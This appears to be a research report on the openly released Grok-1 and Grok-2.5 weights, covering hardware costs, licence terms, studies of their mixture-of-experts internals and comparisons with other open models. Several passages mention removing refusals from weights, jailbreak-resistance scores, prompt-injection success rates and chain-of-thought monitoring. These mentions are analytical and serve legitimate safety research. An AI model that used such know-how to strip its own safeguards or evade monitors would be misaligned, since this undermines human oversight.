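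Nvidia's H100, a widely used data-centre GPU, has 80 GB of memory. Willison estimated that Grok-1 would need about 320 GB, the combined memory of four H100s. That is too tight in practice, because the weights take up 318 GB and the keys and values for a text of the maximum length need another 2.1 GB.

People can also run a compressed copy from ordinary computer memory, but slowly. For every token, the computer must read all the active weights, which at 4 bits come to 57 GB for Grok-2.5 and 42 GB for Grok-1. A computer that reads 100 GB per second can generate at most 1.7 tokens per second with Grok-2.5 and 2.4 with Grok-1. That is enough to try a few prompts, but a test with 10,000 answers of 200 tokens each would take Grok-2.5 about two weeks.

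### Why Grok-2.5 needs eight GPUs

xAI describes the Grok-2.5 files as "TP=8" and tells users to have eight GPUs with more than 40 GB each. TP stands for tensor parallelism, which means splitting each large matrix across several GPUs that work on the same token at the same time.

An expert in Grok-2.5 expands a token's 8,192 numbers to 16,384 and then shrinks them back. In the usual scheme, each of the eight GPUs holds the weights for 2,048 of the expanded entries. It computes those entries, applies the gate to them and multiplies them by its own slice of the shrinking matrix, which gives a partial output of 8,192 numbers. The GPUs then add their eight partial outputs, which gives the same result as the whole matrices because each expanded entry contributes to the output separately. Attention also divides evenly, since each GPU can take eight of the 64 query heads and one of the eight key-value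 heads.

xAI saved the files already cut into eight. To use four GPUs, somebody has to join the slices in pairs and save a new copy, and to use sixteen, they have to cut each slice in half. This requires no training and doesn't change the model. But it takes space for a second set of files, and code that knows which way xAI cut each matrix, because a slice of the expanding matrix and a slice of the shrinking one join along different sides.

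The memory requirement is eight GPUs with 40 GB each, or 320 GB in total, although the download is 539 GB. The weights fit because xAI's launch command uses a setting called "fp8", which converts them to 8-bit numbers as they load. Each GPU then holds about 34 GB of weights. The keys and values for one text of 131,072 tokens add about 4 GB per GPU if the program stores them at two bytes per number, for a total of about 38 GB. Running the model at its published precision requires 67 GB of weights on each GPU, which an H100 can hold. Dell's copy of xAI's page lists one compatible Dell server, the XE9680 with H100s, and marks the entry as deprecated.

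Few research groups own such a machine, so most would rent one. Rental prices vary widely between companies and over time. At an assumed price of $3 per GPU per hour, eight GPUs cost $24 an hour, or $576 a day. Renters also pay while the files download and load. Paying only for the text the model produces would be cheaper for small experiments, but according to xAI's download page, none of the hosting companies that work with Hugging Face offers Grok-2.5. One commenter in the Tildes forum discussion *xAI has open sourced Grok 2.5* expected the cost to stay high even with compressed versions. Another replied that open source meant little to them at such hardware prices, and that they could run Google's Gemma 3 on a laptop.

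### Changing the weights

Some changes need little more than the hardware for running the model. For example, a researcher can switch off an expert or remove a pattern linked to refusals by editing the weights directly.

Retraining every weight takes far more memory. For each weight, the program typically stores a 16-bit value, a 16-bit gradient (the direction in which the weight should move) and two 32-bit running averages, or 12 bytes in all. For Grok-2.5 that adds up to 3.2 TB, which requires at least 41 H100s without counting intermediate results. With Grok-1, the researcher must first convert the 8-bit weights to a finer format, because most training updates to a weight are smaller than the gap between two 8-bit values.

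Low-rank adaptation, or LoRA, needs less memory than training all the weights because it leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small additions to them. Grok-2.5's query matrix has 8,192 × 8,192 weights, or 67 million. LoRA adds the product of two thin matrices, for example 8,192 × 16 and 16 × 8,192, which together have 262,144 weights, about 0.4% as many. The additions take up very little memory, but the researcher still needs enough GPUs to hold the model.

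### Who made the models usable

For Grok-1, xAI supplied the weights and a deliberately inefficient JAX program, and outside developers did most of the work of making the model run in other software. Most researchers use PyTorch, a different programming library, so the files had to be converted to work with their usual tools. HPC-AI Tech, a company that makes training software, published a PyTorch version in March 2024, the month of the release. The volunteers behind llama.cpp, a program that runs compressed models on ordinary computers, added support for Grok-1 that month. vLLM also supports it now.

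Grok-2.5 has worked in SGLang since its release on 23 August 2025, and xAI requires SGLang 0.5.1 or later. People close to xAI probably wrote that support. According to Hugging Face's edit history, an account named lmzheng added the title and licence section to xAI's download page. The name fits Lianmin Zheng, one of SGLang's creators.

The reliance on SGLang made it harder to use other programs. xAI left the chat template out of the download, and its page links to a line of SGLang's source code instead. It also supplied the tokenizer (the file that defines how text splits into tokens) in a format that SGLang reads but most other programs don't. Outside developers converted the tokenizer to the standard Hugging Face format. Others, including Unsloth, made quantized (compressed) copies, and xAI's page now links to ten of these and seven fine-tuned versions.

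### The two licences

The download page calls xAI's licence for Grok-2.5 the Grok 2 Community License. It is now titled *xAI Community License Agreement*, and xAI (2025) last updated it on 4 November, ten weeks after the release. The August wording, quoted by a Tildes commenter, banned training other models but made an exception for fine-tuning "Grok 2". The November wording extends the exception to xAI's materials in general, perhaps because xAI wanted a licence it could reuse for later models.

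| Subject | Grok-1: Apache 2.0 | Grok-2.5: xAI's licence, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Research | Any use | Allowed |
| Commercial use | Any use | Only if the user and its affiliates follow xAI's Acceptable Use Policy |
| Training other models | No limit | No use of the model, its derivatives or its outputs for large language models or general-purpose AI, except to modify xAI's own models |
| Sharing copies | Include the licence, keep existing notices, mark changed files | Include the agreement and a copyright notice, and prominently display "Powered by xAI" |
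| Duration | Permanent and irrevocable | Revocable; ends at once on any breach, and the user must delete all copies and derivatives |
| Lawsuits | Users who sue over patents in the work lose their patent rights to it | Users who claim in court that the model infringes any intellectual property lose the whole licence, unless they are responding to a suit against them |

A company may sell a product built on Grok-2.5 if it meets the licence's conditions. Some news reports got this wrong, including Beebom's *Elon Musk Open-Sources Grok 2.5; Pledges Grok 3 Release in Six Months*, which called the licence non-commercial.

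The difference in how long the licences last matters for research that others need to repeat. A laboratory with a copy of Grok-1 can keep and share it indefinitely if it follows the Apache licence's simple conditions. xAI can revoke the Grok-2.5 licence, which specifies no grounds or notice period for revocation. A laboratory could therefore lose the legal right to repeat an experiment even though it still has the files.

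### What researchers may do with Grok-2.5

The licence clearly allows a researcher to run the model, record its intermediate results, compress it, fine-tune it, and publish the findings. Training a small network to interpret Grok-2.5's intermediate results also seems to be allowed, because that network is not a general-purpose model.

xAI mostly forbids distilling Grok-2.5, which means training a small model to imitate its outputs. If the small model is itself a general language model, the ban applies even to a student project that competes with nobody. This is broader than the rule for xAI's online service, where the *Terms of Service* prohibit customers from using outputs to develop models or services that compete with xAI. The ban on the downloaded model probably doesn't cover training a narrow tool, such as a filter that detects insults, on Grok-2.5's answers. It is less clear whether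 a laboratory may use Grok-2.5 to grade another model's answers during training, because xAI also forbids using the model to "improve" others.

The licence contradicts itself on outputs. Section 2 bans using them to train other large models, while section 4 states that the agreement "does not impose any restrictions or obligations" on their use, modification or sharing. Courts often let a specific rule override a general one, which would favour the ban, but they also often interpret unclear wording against the party that wrote it, which would favour the user. Until a court or xAI settles this, a group can share a collection of Grok-2.5's answers with some confidence, but would take a risk by training a language model on them. Someone who finds the collection online and never uses the model may not have accepted the licence, since xAI ties acceptance to downloading or using its materials.

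The terms may also restrict safety research. Section 5 requires all users, including non-commercial ones, to comply with the Acceptable Use Policy. The version that took effect on 2 January (xAI, 2025) told users not to circumvent safeguards unless they belonged to an official red team (testers who attack a system to find its weaknesses) or had xAI's permission. The current version, published under the company's new name (SpaceXSI, 2026), is much longer and bans jailbreaking (tricking a model into ignoring its limits), adversarial prompting and reverse engineering of the company's models. Read literally, it could prohibit studying which prompts defeat Grok-2.5's refusals or removing those refusals from the weights.

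There is a good argument that the policy doesn't cover a copy of Grok-2.5 on a university's own computer. It applies to people who use the company's "Service", which SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026) defines for individuals as Grok, Grokipedia and its other services, along with related apps, software and websites. A copy that the university runs itself is hardly a service that SpaceXSI provides, and the licence expressly allows modification for research. But the licence applies the policy to the downloaded weights anyway, without explaining how rules for an online service carry over. The licence also links to the policy on a web page that the company can change, so a laboratory that downloaded the model in 2025 cannot be sure which version binds it. Written consent from the company would remove the doubt.

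Publishing a modified version is allowed in principle if it carries the notice and the "Powered by xAI" label. Publishing a version with its refusals removed is risky, because the publisher could be accused of breaching the policy and would then have to delete the model and everything derived from it.

### The dispute over the word "open"

Critics objected to the Grok 2.5 licence within days of the release. The AI engineer Tim Kellogg called it "custom with some anti-competitive terms", as quoted in Dataconomy's *xAI open sources Grok 2.5 model on Hugging Face* (2025). Stefano Maffulli, then executive director of the Open Source Initiative, said that any licence that limits the field of use fails the organisation's definition of open-source software, which is the standard one, according to Hi-Network's *No, Grok 2.5 has not been open-sourced. Here's how you can tell* (2025), a repost of a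 ZDNET article. The article lists the conditions on commercial use, the training ban and the loss of the licence after certain lawsuits as failings.

The first two are decisive because they restrict what people may do with the model. The lawsuit clause is a weaker objection, because Apache 2.0, which the Open Source Initiative approves, also has a lawsuit penalty, though it applies only to some patent lawsuits and removes only patent rights. The article also quotes a commenter who preferred "weights-available" to "open weights" because of the restrictions on use, which is a stricter definition of "open weights" than usual.

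The licence's defenders mostly stress what it permits. Linux Adictos' *xAI releases Grok 2.5 as open source* notes that people can run the model on their own machines and adapt it, which nobody can do with a closed flagship. Jim Love, in Tech Newsday's *xAI Issues Open-Source Grok 2.5* (2025), rejects the label "open source" but compares the terms to those of Meta's Llama 3, which also require attribution and restrict competing uses. Meta's terms also include a limit for products with more than 700 million users, which xAI's do not.

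## What research has been done with the released Grok weights?

Outsiders have published very little research that runs or analyses the Grok weights. One academic group compared the internals of Grok-1 with those of two other mixture-of-experts models, and engineers at the Vector Institute ran a short set of tests on Grok-1 within days of its release. A narrow search found no papers that use the Grok-2.5 weights.

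### How often researchers use the weights

Some papers run the released weights or analyse their values. Others use only the published dimensions, such as the number of layers and experts, to calculate how a model of that shape would perform on particular hardware. Many just cite the release, for example in a list of recent models.

Eight searches in October 2026 (seven on arXiv, a site for research papers, and one on the wider web), together with a few papers already known, turned up six papers that use or mention Grok-1. Lo and colleagues and Asif and colleagues ran the weights. *Duplex* (Yun, Kyung and colleagues, 2024) used only the model's dimensions, to simulate new hardware. The other three cite or describe the model: *MoE++* (2024), on cheaper mixture-of-experts designs, *Toward Cost-Efficient Serving of Mixture-of-Experts with Asynchrony* (2025), and *A Review of Multi-Modal Large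 Language and Vision Models* (2024). The first two are in this group because their reference lists include Grok, and a closer reading might show that one of them belongs in another group.

Of the six, two used the weights, one used the dimensions and three cited the release. That is too few to estimate a proportion. Even if the six were a random sample of everything written about Grok-1, two out of six would be compatible with a true share anywhere from 4% to 78%. The true share is probably well below a third, because searches for work on Grok-1's weights are more likely to find papers that used them. The searches also missed the u-µP paper, which draws on the multipliers in Grok-1's code, so it is closest to the group that used the dimensions. A proper estimate would require listing every paper that cites xAI's repository and checking a random hundred of them.

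A paper can cite Grok-1 without having worked with the model much. The 2024 review reports that Grok-1 scored 73% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, and 63.2% on a coding test. But it wrongly credits OpenAI with releasing the model, and it lists Grok-1 as impossible to fine-tune, although the Apache licence expressly allows fine-tuning.

Yun and colleagues, from Seoul National University and Samsung, used only the model's dimensions in their hardware simulation. This is reasonable because the time a chip needs to multiply two matrices depends on their size and hardly at all on the numbers in them. They wanted to speed up a system that answers many users at once. Grok-1 uses two of its eight experts for each token, so if 32 users each need one more token, each expert processes about eight tokens. For those eight tokens the chip has to read the entire expert from memory, about 1.2 GB at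 16 bits per weight, so it spends most of its time waiting for data. In the group's analysis of two other models, GPUs used less than 11% of their computing power in these expert layers. Their proposed chip adds simple processors next to the memory, and in simulation it handled up to 2.67 times as much work as a GPU system.

The simulation does depend on the weights in one respect, because the router's weights determine which experts process each token. Yun and colleagues had the simulator choose experts at random with equal probability. Lo and colleagues ran Grok-1 on a prompt of about 64 tokens and found that its router spread them fairly evenly among the experts, so this assumption looks reasonable, at least for a short text.

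### What Grok-1's experts have in common

Lo and colleagues studied whether the experts in a mixture-of-experts model learn different things or are near-copies of each other. They compared Grok-1 with Mistral's Mixtral 8x7B and with DeepSeekMoE. They also included Mistral 7B, which has one ordinary block in each layer where Mixtral has eight experts.

They mostly measured cosine similarity, which compares the directions of two lists of numbers and ignores their overall size:

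cos(a, b) = (a · b) / (|a| |b|)

Here a · b means multiplying the lists entry by entry and adding up the results, and |a| is the square root of a · a. Identical lists score 1, unrelated ones score about 0 and opposite ones score −1.

The group first flattened each expert matrix into a list of numbers (201 million of them in Grok-1) and measured the similarity between the lists for every pair of experts in a layer. Most pairs in Mixtral scored between 0.2 and 0.4, while those in Grok-1 and DeepSeekMoE scored close to zero.

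Two experts can compute the same thing and still get a low similarity score, because the order of an expert's neurons is arbitrary. A neuron here is one row of W_up, the matching row of W_gate and the matching column of W_down, and each Grok-1 expert has 32,768 of them. Shuffling them would not change what the expert computes, but it would lower its similarity to the original to about zero. So Lo and colleagues used a matching algorithm to find the order that made two experts as similar as possible. This takes a lot of computing, and they did it only for selected layers. The similarity between Grok-1's experts rose only to around 0.01.

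That increase is not evidence of shared neurons, because two sets of 32,768 random lists, each 6,144 numbers long, would score up to about 0.05 by chance when paired as favourably as possible. In Mixtral, the best order was close to the existing one, so matching neurons were mostly in the same positions already. The group suspects that Mistral started all the experts as copies of the block in Mistral 7B, whose weights score about 0.6 against Mixtral's. Grok-1 shows no sign of this, which fits the belief that xAI trained it from scratch.

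**Routers.** A router holds a list of numbers for each expert and scores the expert by multiplying that list with the token's. The group tested whether experts with similar router lists also have similar weights. For each pair of experts, they compared the similarity of the router lists with the similarity of the averaged neurons, then calculated R², the share of the variation in one that the other accounts for. For W_gate, the matrix that decides which neurons are active, the average R² was 0.40 in DeepSeekMoE, 0.33 in Mixtral and 0.15 in Grok-1. For Grok-1's other two matrices it was 0.04. Eight experts make only 28 pairs, and 28 pairs of unrelated numbers would give an average R² of about 0.04, so only the W_gate result for Grok-1 stands out from chance.

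In Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE, experts that the router treats alike also tend to activate their neurons alike. Lo and colleagues suggest that this happens because the router and W_gate do the same kind of job, one choosing experts and the other choosing neurons, and so learn similar things. Grok-1 follows this pattern in most of its early layers, but after about the 25th layer the correlation is mostly negative, as low as −0.83. The paper does not explain the reversal.

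The group ran each model on text and saved the input to every layer. They then fed each layer its saved input again with all the experts switched on, including those the router had not chosen, and compared the outputs. The text was a six-word prompt, "As an open source alternative to", and ten Wikipedia passages totalling about 1,100 tokens.

On the short prompt, the outputs of Grok-1's experts were highly similar for every token, although their weights were almost completely dissimilar. DeepSeekMoE's experts mostly gave unrelated outputs. Mixtral's fell in between, with low similarity in some deep layers and similarity above 0.8 in the last two.

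| | Mixtral 8x7B | DeepSeekMoE | Grok-1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts per layer (used per token) | 8 (2) | 64 (6), plus 2 shared | 8 (2) |
| Weights per expert | 176 million | 8.7 million | 604 million |
| Similarity of expert weights | mostly 0.2 to 0.4 | near 0 | near 0 |
| The same after reordering neurons | almost unchanged | about 0.01 | about 0.01 |
| R² between router lists and W_gate | 0.33 | 0.40 | 0.15 |
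| Similarity of outputs, short prompt | mixed | mostly near 0 | high |
| Share of neurons active | 99.6% | 99.7% | 25.3% |

The group repeated the work on longer texts, with 266,000 tokens from Wikipedia, 84,000 from school mathematics problems and 188,000 from programming exercises, and got the same results. They did this only for Mixtral and DeepSeekMoE because they lacked the computing resources to include Grok-1. Their findings about the outputs of Grok-1's experts therefore rest on about 1,100 tokens.

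### Does expert size explain the similar outputs?

Lo and colleagues speculate that Grok-1's experts behave alike despite their different weights because each is large enough to learn broad knowledge on its own. In the three models, output similarity rises with expert size, which is consistent with this explanation.

The dimensions also show how it could happen. An expert's output is a weighted sum of the columns of W_down, one column per neuron. An expert in DeepSeekMoE has 1,408 neurons but outputs 2,048 numbers, so there are many outputs it cannot produce. An expert in Grok-1 outputs 6,144 numbers and has about 8,300 active neurons, a quarter of its total, so in principle it can produce anything that another expert produces.

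Mixtral is a problem for this account. Its experts have 14,336 neurons for an output of 4,096 numbers, and nearly all of them are active, so they also have spare capacity. Yet their outputs differ noticeably in the deeper layers, even though their weights are more alike than Grok-1's. Spare capacity may be necessary, but it does not explain why training would push eight separate experts towards the same output. Three models are also too few to isolate the effect of size, because Grok-1 differs from the other two in its activation function, extra normalisations and training data.

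The high similarity could also come from the way the group measured it. A single large value that all the experts share can dominate cosine similarity. For example, setting one entry to 150 in two lists of 6,144 unrelated numbers of typical size 1 raises their similarity from about 0 to 0.79, although the other 6,143 entries are still unrelated. If Grok-1's experts all write a few such large values, they would look alike on this measure even if they did quite different things. Subtracting the average output of the eight experts before comparing them would show whether that is happening.

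The results for the longer passages are also inconclusive. The group measured these with angular similarity, 1 − arccos(cos)/π, which runs from 0 for opposite outputs to 1, with unrelated outputs scoring 0.5. But it reports averages near zero for DeepSeekMoE. That would mean its 64 experts all give opposite outputs, which is impossible because no more than two outputs can all be opposite to one another. Either the charts use a different scale or the formula in the paper is wrong. For Grok-1, the group gives no overall level for the longer passages and notes only that some of the charts resemble those for W_gate.

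Anyone with a machine that can run Grok-1 could test this more directly by sending each token to the experts the router ranked third and fourth and measuring how much the model's predictions get worse. If the experts are interchangeable, the predictions should barely change. In that case, the model could probably do without several of them, which would shrink the download because the experts make up nearly all of it.

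Lo and colleagues trained six small models from scratch, each with 3.6 billion weights, and replaced the experts in a different layer of each model with an ordinary block. The average test score fell from 39.4 with the ordinary block in the first layer to 38.0 with it in the 18th, then recovered to 38.9 with it in the last. They took this as a reason to put more experts in the deeper layers and fewer in the last one. The six models were not designed to differ in expert size, so the experiment doesn't test the size explanation.

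Mixtral's router usually picks the experts with the largest outputs, and the group suggests that developers could build routers on that rule. Grok-1 also differed here. Its router's choices were unrelated to output size on the short prompt, and on the longer passages it tended, if anything, to pick experts with smaller outputs. The group points to the low share of active neurons as a possible cause. Another possible cause is the normalisation after Grok-1's expert block, which leaves the model little to gain from large outputs in themselves. The normalisation would also explain why outputs hardly grow from layer to layer in Grok-1 but do grow in the other two models.

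The group could also compare Mixtral's base model with its post-trained version, and found that post-training left the router's choices largely the same. xAI has not published both versions of any Grok model.

### Tests of what Grok-1 writes

The Vector Institute's tests are the only ones found that measure the quality or safety of Grok-1's text. Asif and colleagues tested Grok-1 on only three of MMLU's 57 subjects because xAI's example program was so slow. They showed the model five worked examples before each question, which helps a base model pick up the format.

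| Model | High school mathematics | College mathematics | Global facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 35.56% | 40% | 48% |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 38.5% | 46% | 51% |
| Grok-1 | 39.63% | 41% | 44% |

They called these results underwhelming for a model with such heavy hardware requirements, and concluded that Grok-1 falls short of the best open models. The scores only weakly support that conclusion. The high school subject has 270 questions, so Grok-1 beat Mixtral by three answers. The other two subjects have 100 questions each, so a score of 41% has a margin of error of about ten points either way, and Mixtral's leads of five and seven points could easily be due to chance. The tests do suggest that Grok-1 had no large advantage over a model with less than a sixth as many weights. They are weak evidence of its overall standing, because all the models struggled with these subjects, and xAI's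 own figure of 73% covers the whole exam.

To test safety, Asif and colleagues had the models continue sentence openings from the hardest part of RealToxicityPrompts, a collection of text that tends to provoke offensive continuations. An automatic service rated the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1. Grok-1 averaged 0.355 and Mixtral 0.378, compared with 0.255 for GPT-3.5 and 0.222 for GPT-4.

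The toxicity gap between Grok-1 and the OpenAI models comes mostly from post-training, which often aims to reduce toxic output. The OpenAI models had been through it and Grok-1's published weights had not, as Asif and colleagues point out. A base model's toxicity comes from its pretraining text, so a result close to Mixtral's is about what one would expect. Asif and colleagues also suggest that the toxicity might be deliberate, because xAI advertised Grok's "rebellious streak", but the advertisement described the chatbot, not the base model.

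### Badly trained tokens and model ancestry

Other researchers have developed methods that need little more than a model's weights and have applied them widely, but their main results don't include Grok models.

*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) describes an automatic search for badly trained tokens. Developers normally build a model's vocabulary from one body of text and train the model on another, so some tokens hardly ever occur in training. When a user types one, the model may produce nonsense or fail to repeat it. The best-known example is " SolidGoldMagikarp", a Reddit username that became a token in GPT-2's vocabulary. The search picks the 2% of tokens whose rows in the token table look most suspicious and asks the model to repeat each one. A token counts as badly trained if the model gives it a probability below 1% even when the prompt makes it the obvious next word.

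Land and Bartolo tested the method on OLMo, a model with public training data, and found that how suspicious a row looked was closely related to how often its token had occurred in training. In their main results, which cover 24 models but no Grok, typically 0.1% to 1% of the vocabulary was badly trained. They continue to add reports on other models online, which may include one on a Grok.

The method would suit both Grok releases. The first step could run on a laptop because it needs only the token table, which is 3.2 GB of the Grok-1 download and 2.1 GB of Grok-2.5's (counting only the input table). Grok-2.5 has separate tables for reading and predicting tokens. In models like this, the input rows of unused tokens often shrink towards zero, so a researcher can look for short rows. Grok-1 uses one table for both, so the researcher has to start from some tokens that are known to be unused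 and look for rows that point the same way. If the Groks are typical, each has between 130 and 1,300 badly trained tokens. These tokens could reveal something about xAI's data, as they did for the programming model StarCoder2, where Land and Bartolo traced several back to a single document.

Other researchers compare weights to find out whether one model descends from another. Bin Adil and Aamir (2026), in *modelDNA*, built a tool for this after several public disputes. In one 2025 dispute, an anonymous group accused Huawei of building a model on Alibaba's Qwen. The group measured how widely the attention weights vary in each layer and found a correlation of 0.927 between the two models, while unrelated models usually score 0.3 to 0.7. Huawei denied the accusation.

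The tool reads small samples from fixed positions in each matrix and compares them with samples from known models. This works because fine-tuning barely changes the direction of the weights. A compressed copy of Mistral 7B had a cosine similarity of 0.998 with the original and 0.003 with an unrelated model of the same shape. In a test on 15 real models with documented parents, the tool identified the right parent in all 13 cases where the parent was among the candidates, and it matched no model to a wrong parent.

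The tool's library holds 37 reference models, and the families that Bin Adil and Aamir name do not include Grok. Two other recent papers on ancestry also use other models. *AttnDiff* (2026) uses Mixtral as its mixture-of-experts example, and *Model-intrinsic, Weight-level, and Training-free Spectral Fingerprinting for Large Language Models* (2026) names models from the Qwen, Mistral, Baichuan and Llama families. Researchers choose models that many people have modified, and the Grok models have few derivatives.

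Adding Grok-2.5 to such a library would still be useful. The tool samples about 524,000 numbers per matrix, so a scan would read roughly 2 GB of the model's 539 GB. That would be enough to check whether a compressed copy on Hugging Face contains xAI's weights. Scans could also help xAI enforce part of its licence by exposing a company that had fine-tuned Grok-2.5 and published the result under another name. They would not detect a new model trained on Grok-2.5's answers, because that model's weights would not be derived from xAI's.

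### Grok-2.5 and the safety tests of later Groks

Three of the searches included the name Grok-2, one each for badly trained tokens, model ancestry and any analysis of the downloaded weights. None returned a paper that used the weights.

Such a paper may still exist. None of the searches specifically targeted studies of Grok-2.5's safety, behaviour or internal workings, or work on compressing either model or running it efficiently. Researchers may also have used the weights without mentioning Grok in a title or summary. The searches do suggest that Grok-2.5 has not become a standard test model in the areas they covered. The licence terms and the need for eight GPUs probably put researchers off. Smaller models in a family attract more work partly because a laboratory can run them on far less hardware.

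Safety researchers test later Grok models through the API. In *aiXamine*, Deniz, Boshmaf and colleagues (2026) from the Qatar Computing Research Institute ran 46 tests on 121 models. They queried closed models online and ran open ones, the largest with about 120 billion weights, on their own machines. Grok 3, Grok 4 and Grok 4.1, which they list as closed, all finished in the top 20.

| Score out of 100 (higher is better) | Grok 3 | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1 |
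|---|---|---|---|
| Resisting jailbreaks | 47.4 | 73.2 | 78.1 |
| Handling harmful requests safely | 94.0 | 97.0 | 88.0 |
| Answering harmless requests | 94.4 | 88.3 | 88.2 |
| Privacy | 67.4 | 68.4 | 68.2 |
| Overall | 73.6 | 76.0 | 75.3 |

The table shows that Grok 4 resisted jailbreaks much better than Grok 3 but was slightly less willing to answer harmless questions. Deniz and colleagues found the same trade-off across the models they tested. They left the companies' content filters on to test what users encounter, so their results don't show whether Grok 4's improvement against jailbreaks came from the model, from a filter in front of it, or from both.

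The same group could also examine the internals of open models. They had noticed that some small Llama and Qwen models, retrained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, did very badly on slightly altered questions. In the worst case, the robustness score fell from 56.9 to 2.6. So they ran the original and retrained models on 50 such questions and compared the numbers in the last layer. The average cosine similarity between the original and retrained models was only 0.09 for Llama and 0.07 for Qwen. A different retraining method, which had done less damage, kept it at 0.83 and 0.53. The group concluded that the first method had reorganised the models internally and made them brittle. Outsiders could run the same comparison on Grok-2.5, but for Grok 3, which scored 47.4, they can only study the answers.

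## How do former flagships compare with small siblings as research material?

Laboratories that study the internals of language models usually pick a model that fits on a machine they already have. OpenAI, Google and Meta all offer models of that size. They also sell access to larger models, which OpenAI and Google keep closed and Meta kept closed until October 2026. OpenAI published two small siblings, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, on 5 August 2025, 18 days before xAI released Grok-2.5. Google has released Gemma models since February 2024, and Meta released Muse Glimmer in August 2026.

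### What the developers disclose about the closed relative

OpenAI gives a general account of how it made the gpt-oss models. *gpt-oss-120b*, a profile by the chip and AI research firm SemiAnalysis, reports from OpenAI's model card that the company trained both models with large-scale distillation and reinforcement learning. It also repeats OpenAI's claim that the larger one nearly matches o4-mini, a closed reasoning model, on core reasoning tests. OpenAI has not published o4-mini's architecture, so outsiders cannot tell whether the two share a design or only score similarly.

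Google says it built Gemma from the research and technology behind Gemini, its closed flagship line. That could mean anything from a shared vocabulary to a shared training recipe.

Meta is more specific. Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026) describes the model as distilled from Muse, Meta's flagship line, down to 30 billion weights. According to Verdict, Meta trained it in three phases:

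- In pretraining, Glimmer learned from the outputs of Muse Spark, on a mix of data similar to the one Meta had used for Muse Spark itself.
- In mid-training, Meta added longer texts, more examples of agents at work (programs that carry out tasks with tools) and fuller records of reasoning.
- In post-training, Meta combined example answers, further distillation and reinforcement learning.

The method in the first phase is logit distillation. Ordinary pretraining tells a model only which token actually came next. Logit distillation gives the small model (the student) the probabilities that the large one (the teacher) assigned to every possible next token, and penalises the difference:

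L = Σ p(t) log(p(t) / q(t))

The sum runs over all tokens t in the vocabulary. p(t) is the teacher's probability for a token, q(t) is the student's, and L is zero only when the two agree on every token. If the text reads "The capital of Australia is" and the teacher gives 90% to "Canberra" and 6% to "Sydney", the student learns both the right answer and which wrong answer the teacher rates most likely, so it picks up some of the teacher's tendencies along with its knowledge.

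The formula compares only outputs, so a student can match its teacher's probabilities while computing them differently. Glimmer must compute them differently at least in part, because it is a dense model (it uses every weight for every token) and Muse Spark is a mixture of experts. Raschka's *Muse Glimmer 30B Architecture Notes* calls Glimmer's design "Gemma-like". Glimmer is therefore better evidence of what Muse Spark tends to write than of how Muse Spark works inside.

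Nobody outside Meta could check this until 15 October 2026, when the company also released the weights of a version of Muse Spark. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) gives its size as 816 billion weights, 42 billion of them active. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026), by Meta's PyTorch team, adds that the model builds on the version Meta launched in August and shares a base model with the newer Muse Spark 1.3. It is therefore a former flagship, and its weights came out about two months after launch, compared with probably a year for Grok-2.5.

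Researchers now have the weights of both the small sibling and its larger relative. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) argues that people who study small open models hope their findings carry over to closed ones but rarely measure whether they do. It proposes several ways to measure how well the models match. Some need only the probabilities of the most likely next tokens, which many companies provide through their APIs, while others need the models' internals. For most closed flagships, outsiders can calculate only the first kind, but with Glimmer and Muse Spark Open they could calculate both. The pairing is imperfect because Glimmer's teacher may have been an earlier version of Muse Spark than the one Meta released.

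Meta also changed the model before publishing it as Muse Spark Open. According to PyTorch, the open version received additional safety post-training so that it would resist misuse without the filters Meta runs around its own service. A study of its refusals would therefore measure a model that Meta's customers did not use. But the Grok-2.5 files probably match what xAI served, and researchers could check them against saved answers. Researchers can't use gpt-oss or Gemma as stand-ins for the flagships in such a test.

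### Design, age and documentation

| Model | Weights published | Total weights | Active weights | Active share | Trained to reason at length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grok-1 | March 2024 | 315.7 billion | 83.8 billion | 26.5% | no |
| Grok-2.5 | August 2025 | 269.5 billion | 114.9 billion | 42.6% | no |
| gpt-oss-120b | August 2025 | 117 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.4% | yes |
| gpt-oss-20b | August 2025 | 21 billion | 3.6 billion | 17% | yes |
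| Muse Glimmer | August 2026 | 30 billion | 30 billion | 100% | yes |
| Muse Spark Open | October 2026 | 816 billion | 42 billion | 5.1% | yes |

The Grok models are the only ones in the table with more than 50 billion active weights. A researcher studying routing in recent mixture-of-experts models might still learn more from the smaller gpt-oss-120b, because its share of active weights is close to that of Muse Spark Open and DeepSeek V3. Grok-2.5 has few large experts and an always-active block, so routing determines much less of its computation.

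Reasoning training is probably the most important difference. Since late 2024, developers have used reinforcement learning to train models to write a long chain of reasoning before they answer. xAI introduced this with Grok 3, so neither of the released Groks has it. Safety researchers want to know, for example, whether the written reasoning reflects what the model computes, and whether a monitor could catch a harmful plan by reading it. According to its download page, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b gives complete access to its chain of thought and lets users set the reasoning effort to low, medium or high. A researcher can run the same question at all three levels and compare the model's internals. Grok-2.5 can write out its steps when asked, but it is unlikely to behave like a model trained to do so with reinforcement learning.

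The Grok models' age also shows in their test scores. On the science test GPQA, xAI reported 56.0% for Grok-2, while Hugging Face lists 83.5% for Muse Glimmer and 85.7% for Gemma 4 31B on the hardest subset. The developers ran these tests themselves, and the two small models could reason at length before answering, so the gap of nearly 30 points reflects both knowledge and test method. It is still large enough to show that "flagship" describes a model's rank among its company's models at a particular time. A researcher who needs a capable model would choose the small siblings over the former flagship.

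They are also better documented. The European Open Source AI Index lists a detailed model card for gpt-oss, covering capabilities, test results, architecture and licensing, although it found no peer-reviewed paper. OpenAI ran the later stages of training with the expert weights rounded to about 4 bits and did all its evaluations on weights in that format, so its published scores apply to the files people download.

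Hugging Face reproduces Muse Glimmer's results on 24 tests, two of which cover safety. One of the two measures how often attackers succeed by planting instructions in material the model reads while it works. They succeeded 28.4% of the time against Glimmer, 25.6% against Gemma 4 31B and 40.3% against Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B. A researcher working on Grok-2.5 would first have to establish such a baseline.

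### The cost of an experiment

Hugging Face tried several kinds of training on Muse Glimmer and listed the practical minimum for each, in H100 GPUs.

| Experiment on Muse Glimmer | H100s needed |
|---|---|
| Running the model | 1 |
| Training small additions (LoRA) on example answers | 1 |
| Retraining all weights on example answers | 8 |
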